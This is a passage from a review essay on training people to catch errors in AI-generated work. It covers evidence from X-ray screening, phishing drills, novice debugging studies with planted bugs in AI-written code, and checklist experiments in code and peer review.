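Lessons and probes also seem to improve different things. Koller and colleagues used response times to estimate how long screeners spent searching a bag and how long they spent on everything else, such as recognising an object and deciding what to do. Training mainly affected the second. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, probes changed where people looked but did not help them recognise a target. If this also holds for reviewers of AI output, planted errors could direct their attention to certain kinds of mistake, but they would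 need lessons to understand why something is a mistake. The comparison is loose because the first study tested professionals searching bags and the second tested students looking at letters.

### Learning what harmless objects look like

A course on threats can't cover those that nobody has thought of. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) tried teaching novices to recognise ordinary objects instead, so that anything unfamiliar would stand out.

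Their first experiment had three groups of 20 people. Each person sorted 196 X-ray pictures of single objects into categories and learned the right answer after each one. One group saw only threats, another saw only safe objects, and the third saw equal numbers of both. Then everyone judged 168 bags, half of which contained a threat that nobody had seen in training.

| Training | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
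|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats only | 74% | 38% | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Safe objects only | 62% | 15% | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Both | 70% | 19% | 1.45 | 0.19 |

The group that had studied only threats found the most threats, but it also flagged more than a third of the safe bags. Its d′, which measures how well people distinguish threats from safe bags, was the lowest, so comparing the courses by hit rate alone would be misleading.

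The case for studying safe objects alone is weaker than these d′ values suggest. Recalculating with s at 0.5, as Sterchi and colleagues advise, gives about 1.01 for threats only, 1.04 for safe objects only and 1.22 for both. Combined training still scores higher than threats alone, but the advantage of safe objects alone almost disappears. The participants were novices, though, so the original figures may be more accurate.

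The experiment had no test before training and no untrained group, so it can only compare the courses with one another. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues left out the test because they feared it would encourage all participants to search for threats.

Three further experiments tested ways to improve on the method. Sorting safe objects by meaning, such as clothing or household goods, worked no better than sorting them alphabetically. Paying people up to £4 extra for good results made no difference. In the same experiment, the hit rate was 67% in ordinary bags and about 41% in bags where the objects overlapped more.

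In the last experiment, 32 people attended two sessions on different days. Half did a longer course of sorting exercises with some practice on full bags, and the other half spent the same time on practice alone. The course group had a d′ of 1.62 and the practice group 1.37, a difference just short of statistical significance. In ordinary bags, the course group found 81% of threats and the practice group 74%, with similar false-alarm rates. In overlapping bags, the rates were 44% and 41%. Practice with feedback therefore achieved most of what the full course did.

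Reviewers of AI output could likewise study sound work alongside faulty work. A novice who has seen only bad statistical analyses may mistake any unfamiliar method for an error. But sound reports vary more than phones and shoes do, and it is unknown whether a few hundred examples would be enough.

### Phishing drills

Phishing drills plant errors in the work of people who are busy with other tasks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a healthcare organisation in California. Each employee received one fake phishing email a month for eight months between January and October 2023.

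Employees in the control group who clicked on the link saw an ordinary error message. Those in the other four groups who clicked learned that they had fallen for a test and received a lesson, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. In two of these groups, the lesson was about phishing in general. In the other two, it explained the warning signs in the email the person had just received.

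On average, the training groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for the type of email and other factors, Ho and colleagues estimated that training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%. The wording of the email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. For the vacation email, the control group's rate was 31.0%, and the trained groups' rates ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%.

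Ho and colleagues also checked whether a separate yearly course on computer security helped. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it showed no sign of a benefit that fades with time.

One reason for the weak result is that few people received a lesson each month. About 10% of recipients fell for the median email, and the rest saw no lesson. In the second month, around nine in ten members of the training groups had never seen one. The 1.7-point average includes these people, so the effect on those who had seen a lesson was probably larger. Those who hadn't seen one may still have needed it, because 56% of all employees clicked at least once over the eight months.

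People who did get a lesson usually closed it early. More than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the type of lesson, lasted zero seconds. People completed only 24% of the lessons. They were no less likely to finish a repeat lesson than their first, so boredom from repetition doesn't explain the low completion rate.

People who had completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who had been offered one and not finished it. Completing a page of advice was not linked to lower odds. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lessons taught people something, because if finishers were just more careful, those who finished the advice page should have done better too. But the interactive lesson required an answer to every question, so those who finished it may have been an especially careful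 minority. The trial did not assign anyone to finish a lesson, so it can't show whether the lesson or the carefulness of those who finished it explains the difference.

Like the airport records, the trial leaves out false alarms. It counted clicks on fake phishing emails but not how often people ignored or reported legitimate emails. Even the small improvement could therefore come from people becoming more suspicious of email in general, rather than better at spotting phishing. Ho and colleagues cite another trial in which training worked no better than emails warning people about the consequences of failing future tests, which would be consistent with that explanation.

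### Why screeners improved and email users did not

The screeners practiced much more than the hospital employees. They did a 20-minute session with X-Ray Tutor every week, and each session covered 150 to 300 images. The hospital employees received eight emails, and many of them spent only seconds on a lesson. Practice time can't fully explain the difference in results, though, because the less effective programs for screeners reportedly took just as long. Among the hospital employees, more total time on lessons was not associated with fewer clicks either, but that finding is hard to interpret because only people who keep clicking can spend much time on lessons.

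Attention probably matters as well. Screeners' main task is to look for threats, and they know the system records their results. An employee who opens an email about vacation policy is trying to learn the policy, and the organisation had assured its staff that the tests would not affect their jobs. People who use AI to write a report are often like the employee, because they want to finish the report and checking it interrupts them. Someone who reviews AI output all day is more like a screener. A bonus for accuracy did not help Muhl-Richardson and colleagues' novices, but they were already giving the task their full attention for an hour.

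Feedback also differs between the two settings. A screener who finds a fake threat learns at once that it was fake, while an employee who ignores a fake phishing email learns nothing and may not even have noticed it. Becker and colleagues found that probes could work without feedback, but their students were looking for a letter and knew when they had seen it. A reviewer who passes over a doubtful figure in an AI-written report is less likely to know that it was an error. A drill for reviewers should therefore reveal every planted error afterwards, including to people who caught it.

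The explanation with the most direct support is that the screeners' targets vary less than phishing emails do. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, students improved only on the letters in the probes, and the screeners' training has been shown to transfer only to objects of similar shape. Guns look much alike, but a phishing email about a password has little in common with one about vacation policy. However, nobody has varied all these factors within one trial. The two groups were also measured differently, since most of the screeners' gains come from tests they knew they were taking, while the hospital measured what people did on an ordinary working day.

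AI systems make both kinds of error. Invented references are similar from one report to the next, so a reviewer who has practised looking them up can do the same with new ones. The averaged and summed film charts had no visible flaw that a reviewer could learn to recognise. Errors of the first kind are therefore better to plant. The collection would need regular replacement, as the airport's library did, because reviewers get to know the examples and new AI models may make different mistakes.

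## Can novice programmers learn to review and test AI-generated code?

A reviewer can run code and see whether the result is right, which isn't possible with most other AI-generated work. Training is also easier to study, because researchers can put a known bug into a program and check automatically whether a student has removed it. Several studies have done this with hundreds of beginners. But one of the largest measured how well students repair a bug after a failed test has revealed it, which is a different skill from noticing the bug unprompted.

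### What checking code involves

Someone reviewing code has to read it, predict what it will do with a given input, write a test that could fail, find the faulty line and repair it. A test pairs an input with the answer that correct code should give.

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, set beginners the task of finding the last zero in an array, which is a numbered row of values. In one faulty version of the code, the loop started one position past the end of the array. In the programming language C, a function with that bug could look like this:

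```c
int lastZero(int array[], int size) {
    for (int i = size; i >= 0; i--) {
        if (array[i] == 0) {
            return i;
        }
    }
    return -1;
}
```

C numbers array positions from 0, so the values 4, 0, 7 are at positions 0, 1 and 2. The loop should start at position 2, which is size − 1, and work backwards. Instead it starts at position 3 and reads whatever is in memory just after the array.

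An obvious test is to run the function on 4, 0, 7, for which the right answer is 1. The faulty code passes this test unless the memory after the array happens to hold a zero, so a pass proves little. A better test stores four values, 4, 0, 7, 0, but gives the function a size of 3. The right answer is still 1, because the last zero is outside the range, but the faulty code returns 3 every time. Thinking of a test that checks the edge of the array is harder than fixing the bug, which only requires changing `size` to `size - 1`.

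A test's expected answer also has to come from the task description. A reviewer who works it out by reading the faulty code will write a test that the faulty code passes.

Many beginners struggle even to work out what a program should do and predict what it will do. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students who had completed one programming course. In each of five tasks, the students read a description of a function and predicted what it should return for three inputs. Then they read AI-written code for the function and predicted what that code would return. They got all three predictions right for 59% of the descriptions but only 32.5% of the programs.

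Half of the programs were faulty, and students did significantly worse on those. Although Zi and colleagues had reminded them that the code might contain bugs, 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code did something else. They had apparently worked out what the code was meant to do and assumed it worked. Unfamiliar code was another obstacle, as more than half of the students reported Python features they did not know, such as `word[::-1]`, which reverses a word.

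### Planting bugs in an AI assistant's code

AI models now solve most beginners' exercises correctly, so students who use them get little practice at finding mistakes. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues dealt with this by planting bugs in the assistant's answers, much as airports plant fake weapons in images of passengers' bags. They used a website where students describe a program in plain English, an AI model (GPT-4o-mini) writes it in C, and the site runs it against a set of hidden tests. The site handled each piece of code as follows:

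1. If the code failed a hidden test, the student received it unchanged. The researchers call this a natural bug.
2. If the code passed, the site sent it back to the same model with instructions to write five versions with a realistic bug.
3. The site gave the student the first version that ran but failed a hidden test. This is an injected bug.
4. If none of the five versions qualified, the student received the original, correct code. This happened in 7% of exchanges.

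Students could edit faulty code or send the model a new request. If a new request produced correct code, the site usually added another bug, so students had to edit code themselves to finish most tasks.

The study ran in 2025 as a graded assignment in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Students had a week to complete it and could work at home. Of the 1,037 enrolled students, 917 tried at least one of the five tasks. The analysis covers 2,636 sessions, counting one student's work on one task as a session, and 90% of sessions ended with a working program.

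The table shows how often students succeeded with their first response in a session, if that response was to faulty code.

| What the student did first | Success after an injected bug | Success after a natural bug |
|---|---|---|
| Any response | 89.9% | 51.2% |
| Edited the code | 92.2% | 63.3% |
| Sent a new request | 87.7% | 43.3% |

These results don't show that injected bugs are easier to deal with in general, because students saw an injected bug only after their request had produced correct code. They had therefore already described the task well, and the injected bug was the only fault in the code. A natural bug could mean that the student had misunderstood the task or left something out of the request. Among students who edited the code, the median change was 4 characters after an injected bug and 24 after a natural one.

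The mix of tasks also differed between natural and injected bugs. In the hardest task, adding binary numbers, 93% of first responses were to natural bugs and 4% were to injected ones. In an easier task, counting the negative values in an array, 33% were to natural bugs and 50% were to injected ones. The task mix can't fully explain the higher success after injected bugs, because success was also higher after them within each of the four tasks that had enough data to compare.

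The success rate for new requests is especially misleading. It counts a request as successful if the model's next code passed the hidden tests before the site added a new bug. When the site had injected a bug, the model's original code was correct, so a student could often "succeed" by asking again without reading the code. The figures for editing are more informative because the student had to produce a working program.

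Even those figures measure repair more than detection. The assignment warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. The site also showed them which test had failed, so they knew there was a bug and had an example of what it did. *Designing for Novice Debuggers* (Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which novices could generally fix a bug once they had found it, but struggled most with the earlier stages. A 92% success rate at repair is therefore compatible with a much lower rate of detection.

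The study also can't show whether students learned anything. No group did the same tasks without injected bugs, and nobody took a later test without help. Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest comparing classes with and without injected bugs. After the tasks, about half of the students agreed that the bugs had been easy to find and fix. In a sample of 204 written comments, students most often named debugging and understanding code as the benefits. These are opinions about learning, and students who had just received credit for fixing bugs may well have overestimated how much they learned.

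Bug injection works well for producing practice material. The site created 440 distinct bugs across the five tasks, including counters that increased by two and reversed comparisons. But almost every program that students saw was faulty, while a current AI model's code for a simple task is usually correct. Students could learn to expect a bug every time, and the study did not measure false alarms, which would reveal this.

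### Does debugging practice improve debugging?

In *BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024), another system for producing exercises, students write the failing test themselves. They see a description of a function and a faulty version of it, then give an input, the wrong answer that the faulty code returns for it, and the right answer. For example, one function should add up the positive numbers in a list but adds up the negative ones instead. For the input 1, −2, 3, the faulty answer is −2 and the right one is 4. Students need to understand both the task and the code to do this, so guessing that something is wrong isn't enough.

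The exercise is hard for beginners. The researchers gave it to 741 students near the end of an introductory C course. When the bugs were AI-written, 67% of students succeeded on the first of three problems and about 40% on each of the other two. One of the researchers' examples shows why. A program that averages rainfall divides by zero when there are no valid readings, but a test with three ordinary readings gives the right average and doesn't reveal the error.

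BugSpotter did not test students before or after the practice, so these figures describe their performance but cannot show whether they learned anything. Students did about equally well on bugs written by AI and bugs written by an instructor, so trainers could use AI to produce exercises of similar difficulty with much less work.

*How to Teach Programming in the AI Era?* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested students before and after they practised with HypoCompass, a system in which an AI model plays a beginner who needs help with faulty code and the student plays the teaching assistant. The student writes a set of tests, chooses one that reveals the bug, and picks an explanation of the bug from a list of similar ones. If the explanation is right, the model corrects the code. Otherwise, it expresses confusion and points out how the code's behaviour contradicts the explanation.

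Nineteen students from four US institutions took a test, used HypoCompass on two problems with three faulty programs each, and took a second test, all within about an hour. Their scores rose by 11.7%, and they finished 13.6% faster. The gains differed between the two skills in the test:

| Skill | Average score before | Change in score | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests that cover likely errors | 54% | +6.1% | −23.6% |
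| Explaining a bug from failed tests | 38% | +15.8% | −9.0% |

This is weak evidence that HypoCompass teaches debugging. There was no comparison group, and the students practised on the same problem as in the first test, which could have made them more comfortable with the format. However, half of the students took the two tests in the opposite order, and the bugs in the tests were different from those in the practice. If the gain is real, it extends at least to new bugs of a similar kind.

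Scores also improved more for explaining a bug than for choosing tests. Explaining started from tests that had already failed, so the larger gain was in the later stage of checking. Choosing a good test matters more when someone doesn't yet know whether the code has a bug. Ma and colleagues caution that the questions on choosing tests may have been easier, leaving less room to improve.

### Learning to write tests

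If novices could write good tests, they would not need to spot bugs by reading the code. Teachers can measure how good a set of tests is with mutation testing. A program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change that should break it, and runs the student's tests on each copy. The mutation score is the share of copies that fail at least one test. It is like a hit rate for planted errors, except that the student's tests find the errors.

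*Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of AI help for students writing software tests. One group used TestCompass, a tutor that finds parts of the code their tests have not yet run and suggests a behaviour to test, but does not write the tests. The other group could have any general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, write tests for them. All 18 students tested the same two Java programs, a simulated Mars rover and a bowling scorer, which the researchers supplied.

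Students with TestCompass did more of the work themselves. They spent 73% of their time writing, revising and inspecting tests for the rover program, compared with 32% in the other group, and 59% compared with 23% for the bowling program. Their average mutation scores were lower, at 79% against 85% for the rover program and 81% against 92% for the bowling program, but neither difference was statistically significant.

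Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that students can write effective tests with suggestions alone. The sample is too small to support that, because a study with eight students in one group and ten in the other could easily have missed a real disadvantage. On both programs, students with general AI also wrote tests that on average covered more of the requirements and more lines of the code. The groups were not fully random either, because the researchers moved one student who was assigned to TestCompass but used a general assistant instead.

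The study also does not show that either group learned to test. Students rated their knowledge of testing at 3.0 out of 5 before and after the session, whichever tool they used. They did not write tests without help at the end, which would have shown any difference in skill. Doing more of the work might well lead to more learning, but an hour and a half may be too short to show it. Fang and colleagues also cite an earlier classroom study in which students received instructor-written hints about the changes their tests had missed. The students' ability to detect such changes improved by a small but statistically significant amount.

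High scores with AI help are weak evidence of a student's own ability. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), students with AI help averaged a mutation score of 89%, compared with 79% for developers in an earlier study. Most of that difference may be due to the AI.

Mutation scores are also limited as a measure of how well someone can review AI-written code, because they measure whether tests detect changes to the original program, which is assumed to be correct. Suppose an AI writes a discount function that wrongly excludes orders of exactly $100, and a student takes the expected answers from the function's output. The student's tests could detect every change to the function and still pass on the faulty original. A better exercise would give students faulty code and score their tests on whether those tests fail on it and pass on a corrected version. BugSpotter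 does this for single functions, though its students already know that a bug exists.

### Finding a bug when no test fails

Without a failed test, beginners miss most bugs even in very short programs. MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding Logic Errors*, showed 964 students in an introductory C course three functions, each with a single loop. Each student saw either a correct version or one of three faulty versions of each function. The researchers asked the students to list any errors and told them the code might be correct. The students identified 34.5% of the planted bugs.

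The students gave the right answer for 92.8% of the correct programs, but this figure may make false alarms look too rare. The researchers counted a blank answer as "no bug", and 483 of the 700 answers about correct programs were blank. Of the other 217 answers, 51 (about 24%) wrongly reported a bug. Some students who left a blank may have checked the code and found nothing, and others may not have tried.

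These figures can't give a reliable d′ because MacNeil and colleagues scored faulty and correct code by different standards. They counted a bug as found only if the student identified it correctly, so a student who sensed that the code was faulty but blamed the wrong line was scored as missing it. For correct code, they counted any reported error as a false alarm. Students may therefore have been somewhat better than the 34.5% suggests at telling faulty code from correct code, although not at saying what was wrong with it.

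The gap between that 34.5% and the 92% of students who repaired an injected bug by editing does not show how much a failed test helps, because the studies used different programs and scored different things. To measure that, researchers would have to give similar students the same faulty programs and show the failed test to only half of them.

Experience with programming does not remove the problem. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones. They were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence would have been little help in deciding which judgments to recheck. If each judgment was a choice between correct and incorrect,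 they flagged 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.6.

*Context-Specific Instruction* (Zhang, Roy and Arnaoudova, 2025) provides the best evidence that training helps people find bugs without a failed test to guide them. The researchers gave 44 computer science students programs of about 150 to 4,000 lines, each with one planted bug. The students had to identify the faulty line and explain what was wrong with it, without changing the code or using automated search.

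In each session, the students first practised on one program and then learned where its bug was. After that, they took a test on a different program without any instructions. The four groups differed only in the instructions they received during practice:

- One group had no instructions.
- Another had three general steps, such as getting an overview of the code.
- A third had detailed steps that would fit any program, such as starting where the program starts and tracing what happens next.
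- The last had the same detailed steps with examples from the program in front of them, including the names of files and the numbers of lines to look at.

After one session, 80% of the last group found the bug in the test program, compared with 20% to 44% in the other groups. They also took about 13 minutes, while the others took 27 to 31. The students no longer had the instructions and hadn't seen the program before, so they must have learned something from the worked example that they could apply elsewhere. General debugging advice helped much less, which suggests that a page of principles may not be enough to train reviewers.

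However, each group had 11 students, so a single student could change a group's result by about nine percentage points. The students were also more experienced than those in the other studies, with an average of four years of programming.

Students in the last group again scored 80% after a three-week break. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence that the skill lasted. But the final session, like every earlier one, began with another practice program and set of instructions, so the students could have forgotten much of the skill and relearned it half an hour before the test. A test at the start of that session would have shown how much they remembered.

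The trial also did not test whether students could tell if a program had a bug, which a reviewer of AI code has to decide first. The researchers told students that every program contained exactly one bug and produced the wrong output. A student who found nothing suspicious therefore knew to keep looking, while a reviewer at work might conclude that the code was fine. The BugSpotter, HypoCompass and TestCompass studies did not ask students to decide whether a program was faulty either. There is therefore some evidence that training helps novices locate a bug they know exists, but these trials provide none that it helps them notice one, or do so without also flagging correct code.

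The kind of bug also matters. Most injected bugs in the Auckland study were small slips in a single place, as were the planted bugs in the other studies. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 34 software practitioners and researchers who use language models. The respondents found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify, but had trouble when the model had misunderstood the task, made an assumption without checking it or left out an unusual case. Practice at spotting small slips, such as a loop that starts in the wrong place, may not help novices notice when a well-written program solves the wrong problem.

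Knowing the task may help more with those bugs than knowing the programming language. In Zi and colleagues' study, students predicted the code's output correctly in 42% of the tasks whose description they had understood, and in 18% of the others. Stronger students may just have been better at both understanding descriptions and predicting output. Still, someone who knows what a program should do can write down a few inputs and the right answers before looking at the code, including unusual cases such as an empty list or an order of exactly $100. A sales manager could do that without being able to read the program, but might need help running it. Code-review checklists could prompt reviewers to try such cases. Teaching novices to test code this way is promising, but it still needs a trial that compares trained and untrained people on AI-written code that is sometimes correct.

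## Do checklists help reviewers find more errors?

With a checklist, reviewers testing code can read which cases to try, such as an empty list or an order of exactly $100, instead of having to remember them. The checklist can also pass on a little expertise, because its author knew that such cases often go wrong and the reviewer may not. It should also reduce the load on working memory, where people hold a small amount of information while they use it.

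A checklist can narrow reviewers' attention to the errors it lists. Checklists are usually based on past errors, so reviewers who rely on them may miss whole classes of new ones, as Akinola and Osofisan (2009) point out in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*. Reviewers may also feel they have finished once they reach the last item, and each item gives them another chance to flag something that is fine.

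Researchers have tested aids that control the reviewer to different degrees. The least restrictive is a single instruction, such as to look for security flaws. A plain checklist names specific points but lets reviewers decide when and how to check them. A guided checklist presents the points one at a time, shows which part of the work each applies to, and requires an answer before the reviewer can continue.

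### An instruction or a list?

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) compared an instruction with two plain lists. They asked 150 people, most of them experienced software developers, to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted security flaws. After a database error, the program wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, a scrambling method that attackers can break.

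One group received no special instruction, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also had to work through a checklist, either a general one of 22 items or a list of seven items chosen to fit this code. Both lists had an item relevant to each flaw.

| What reviewers received | Found the password in the log | Found the weak method |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 3% (1 of 33) | 21% (7 of 33) |
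| Instruction only | 46% (19 of 41) | 61% (25 of 41) |
| Instruction and general list | 46% (16 of 35) | 57% (20 of 35) |
| Instruction and tailored list | 46% (19 of 41) | 68% (28 of 41) |

The instruction made a large difference, and the checklists added no significant improvement. Across both flaws, the hit rate rose from 12% to 54% with the instruction alone, which is between four and five times as high. Braz and colleagues say that reviewers who received the instruction were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

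Even with a checklist, some reviewers missed the weak method because they didn't know enough to answer the item. One, who "wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable," had judged it a good choice. The item prompted a few others to look the method up, as a novice would have to do.

The experiment does not rule out a useful benefit from checklists, because with about 40 people per group it could easily have missed a gain of 15 percentage points. It also does not show whether the instruction had drawbacks. Braz and colleagues did not report false alarms, and they had removed other faults from the code, so they could not test whether people looking for security flaws overlooked ordinary bugs.

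### When reviewers do not understand the work

A guided list might suit novices better, since it also shows them where to look. One study tested this idea with 70 professional Java developers at an outsourcing company in India, most of whom seldom reviewed code. Each developer reviewed one short code change with three defects and two long changes with nine and ten defects. One group had no aid, another had an 18-item checklist, and the third had a guided version of the same checklist that went through the code piece by piece. Every defect related to at least one item on the list.

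All three groups did badly. On average, developers found 12.5% of the defects in the short change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the long ones. In the hardest change, that is about one defect for every four reviewers. Developers with the guided list found more defects in the short change, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for stress, review time and hours already worked that day. In one of the long changes, they found fewer. Developers with the plain list found more defects per minute in the hardest change. With so few defects found and so many comparisons, any of these differences could be due to chance.

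On the long changes, the developers answered fewer than half of the questions about the code correctly, which may explain why the checklists helped so little. A checklist item can direct a reviewer to the right part of a program, but that is little use if the reviewer cannot tell what that part does.

The results on mental effort were mixed too. Developers with the plain list reported less effort on the hardest change, as expected from the argument about working memory. But on the short change, those who reported more effort found more defects, so making a review feel easier may be the wrong goal.

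In a smaller experiment, a checklist may have made reviewers find fewer errors. Akinola and Osofisan gave 20 final-year computer science students in Nigeria a 156-line program with 18 planted errors. The ten students without a checklist found 46% of the errors on average, and the ten with one found 33%. Both groups reported about three false alarms each. Akinola and Osofisan combined the students into hypothetical teams before comparing them and reported no significant difference. But a t-test on the individual scores they published gives a p-value of about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The students with the checklist also spent less time, 42 minutes on average against 59, possibly because they stopped when they reached the end of the list.

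### Checklists, test results and model solutions

Both of those experiments used code with planted errors. In *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, Strickroth (2026) studied natural errors, though students rather than an AI system had made them. In an introductory Java course in Munich, 168 students wrote 622 reviews of one another's programs. In each round, students were randomly assigned a checklist, automated test results, a model solution or no support.

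Automated tests could show whether a program was correct in four of the tasks, which together had 566 reviews. In the table, any rating below full marks counts as a flag, and the d′ values are calculated from Strickroth's counts.

| Support | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 7% | 1.04 |
| Checklist | 45% | 11% | 1.12 |
| Test results | 38% | 2% | 1.70 |
| Model solution | 30% | 11% | 0.72 |

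Students with a checklist flagged more of the faulty programs, but also more of the correct ones, so most of the difference could come from a greater readiness to flag. If the curve for faulty programs is twice as wide as the one for correct programs (s = 0.5), sensitivity rises more clearly, from 0.37 to 0.63. But the four groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. They also reviewed different mixes of programs, because nobody had a checklist in the first task.

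The high d′ for test results depends on a single false alarm among 43 correct programs. Students also did not always act on the results. In the only task where they saw results from the same tests used to decide whether a program was correct, they still accepted 60% of the faulty programs. They may have misread the results or thought the programs were good enough.

Model solutions were the students' favourite kind of support, chosen by ten of the 23 who answered a question about it, while three chose checklists. Students said that model solutions made them more certain, but those who had one were the worst at telling faulty programs from correct ones. How closely a program resembles the model is not a reliable test of whether it is correct.

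Downloading the program, which allowed students to run it, was a better sign of success. In the 35 reviews where students downloaded it, they flagged 71% of the faulty programs and none of the correct ones, compared with 32% and 8% in the other reviews. Students chose whether to download, so the careful or capable ones may have done so more often. Still, the result suggests that checklists could be improved by giving students specific tests to run. One of Strickroth's items read, "The ISBN validity checks are correct and cover all cases." A student could agree with that without checking anything. Asking students to enter a book number with a wrong last digit would have given them a test to run and a result to look at.

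### A checklist for missing information

The strongest results for a checklist come from medical research. For *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. Each checked one manuscript with COBPeer, an online tool based on CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting such trials.

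COBPeer covers eight parts of the guideline, such as how the researchers generated the random sequence that assigned patients to treatments. It breaks each part into bullet points, and the reviewer marks whether the manuscript reports each one. For a ninth item, the reviewer checks whether the main outcome in the manuscript is the one the researchers had entered in a public register. Before using the tool, the junior researchers practised on two extracts for each part of the guideline and received detailed feedback.

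Experienced researchers then assessed the same manuscripts to establish what was missing. The junior researchers had flagged 84% of the inadequate items and 37% of the adequate ones, which gives a d′ of 1.31. On average, they made about three correct flags and two false ones per manuscript. The journals' reviewers had raised concerns about 19% of the inadequate items and 20% of the adequate ones, which gives a d′ of about zero.

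That comparison overstates the tool's benefit. The journals had not asked their reviewers to check these nine items, and Chauvin and colleagues treated any item a reviewer didn't mention as approved. The near-zero d′ therefore reflects what usual peer review picks up rather than what those reviewers could have found. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, an instruction alone produced most of the improvement, but Chauvin and colleagues had no group that received only an instruction. They also had no group that used the tool without the training, so their study cannot separate the effects of the two.

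Results also differed greatly from item to item:

| What the junior researchers checked | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of the trial | 89% | 5% | 2.9 |
| How the random sequence was generated | 76% | 15% | 1.8 |
| Change of main outcome | 61% | 23% | 1.0 |
| Numbers of patients at each stage | 92% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Reporting of harms | 97% | 92% | 0.5 |

It is easy to see whether a report gives a registration number. For harms, however, the junior researchers flagged almost every manuscript, so their 97% hit rate means very little. This may be partly because the tool marked an item as incomplete if a single bullet point was missing, while the experts did so only if the gap would seriously hinder someone trying to use the trial's results. Reviewers can therefore follow a checklist correctly and still raise false alarms if it is stricter than its purpose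 requires.

### Which errors can a checklist reach?

Reviewers need different knowledge to find a mistake than to find an omission. They only need to know what an explanation of how patients were assigned to treatments looks like to notice that a report lacks one, but they need to know which methods work and why to notice that the method was unsuitable. A trial report can satisfy every item in COBPeer and still draw the wrong conclusion from its data. Chauvin and colleagues intended the tool to handle the simple checks so that senior reviewers could concentrate on matters that require expertise. Some short courses try to teach peer reviewers how to judge such matters.

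The difference matters for AI-generated work because language models readily fill gaps with plausible text. A reviewer who checked only whether Gemini's account of the invented Brussels summit had outcomes and sources would have passed it. A checklist item is better at catching invented content if it has the reviewer check the text against something outside it, as COBPeer's ninth item does. With it, the junior researchers caught 61% of the changed outcomes, while the journals' reviewers caught 11%. But the junior researchers also raised false alarms about 23% of the other manuscripts, compared with 2% for the journals' reviewers.

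A checklist can help a novice catch an error only if its author foresaw the error and the novice can check for it by looking at the page or following a procedure. Invented references, missing units and totals that do not add up meet both conditions. The weak password method meets them only if the checklist item names MD5 or tells the reviewer to look up the method.

A checklist could also help reviewers notice some omissions. In Virk and Liu's experiment, none of the sales and marketing staff noticed that an AI's analysis had tried only past levels of advertising. A checklist could have prompted them to check whether the AI had tried higher levels. But someone would have had to think of that check beforehand, and a list that covered every such omission would be too long to use.

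### Questioning an AI system's plan

An alternative is to ask reviewers open questions that make them look for the weak point themselves. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on AI output in an experiment with 214 people. Each did five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, for which an AI model had produced a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones.

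Before giving their final verdict, participants in one group had to choose a step and say what the AI had assumed in it, either by picking a suggested answer or writing their own. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

People who answered the question about assumptions judged the work correctly more often and accepted fewer faulty plans than those who answered the what-if question. But neither group differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues still conclude that asking about assumptions reduces overreliance on AI.

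A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, makes that conclusion harder to accept. Accuracy in this analysis is 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, the reverse of the order in the first analysis. The order of the tasks is also reversed, with higher accuracy on faulty plans than on sound ones. The researchers may have accidentally swapped right and wrong answers in the second analysis, in which case it would support the question about assumptions. But Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent and do not explain the conflict, so we cannot yet conclude from the experiment that either question works better than a button.

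Interviews with 12 other people give a reason to keep testing the idea. Both questions often led participants back to source material they had skimmed or not opened, the step people checking AI output tend to skip. One weakness is that an AI model wrote the suggested assumptions. The suggestions are unlikely to include assumptions the model made but has not detected, such as that a yearly figure should be an average and not a total.

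### Taking the list away

None of these experiments retested people without the aid. The junior researchers had COBPeer open while they reviewed, and Ghosh and colleagues' participants gave their verdicts straight after answering the questions. It is therefore unknown whether using a checklist makes people better at reviewing without one.

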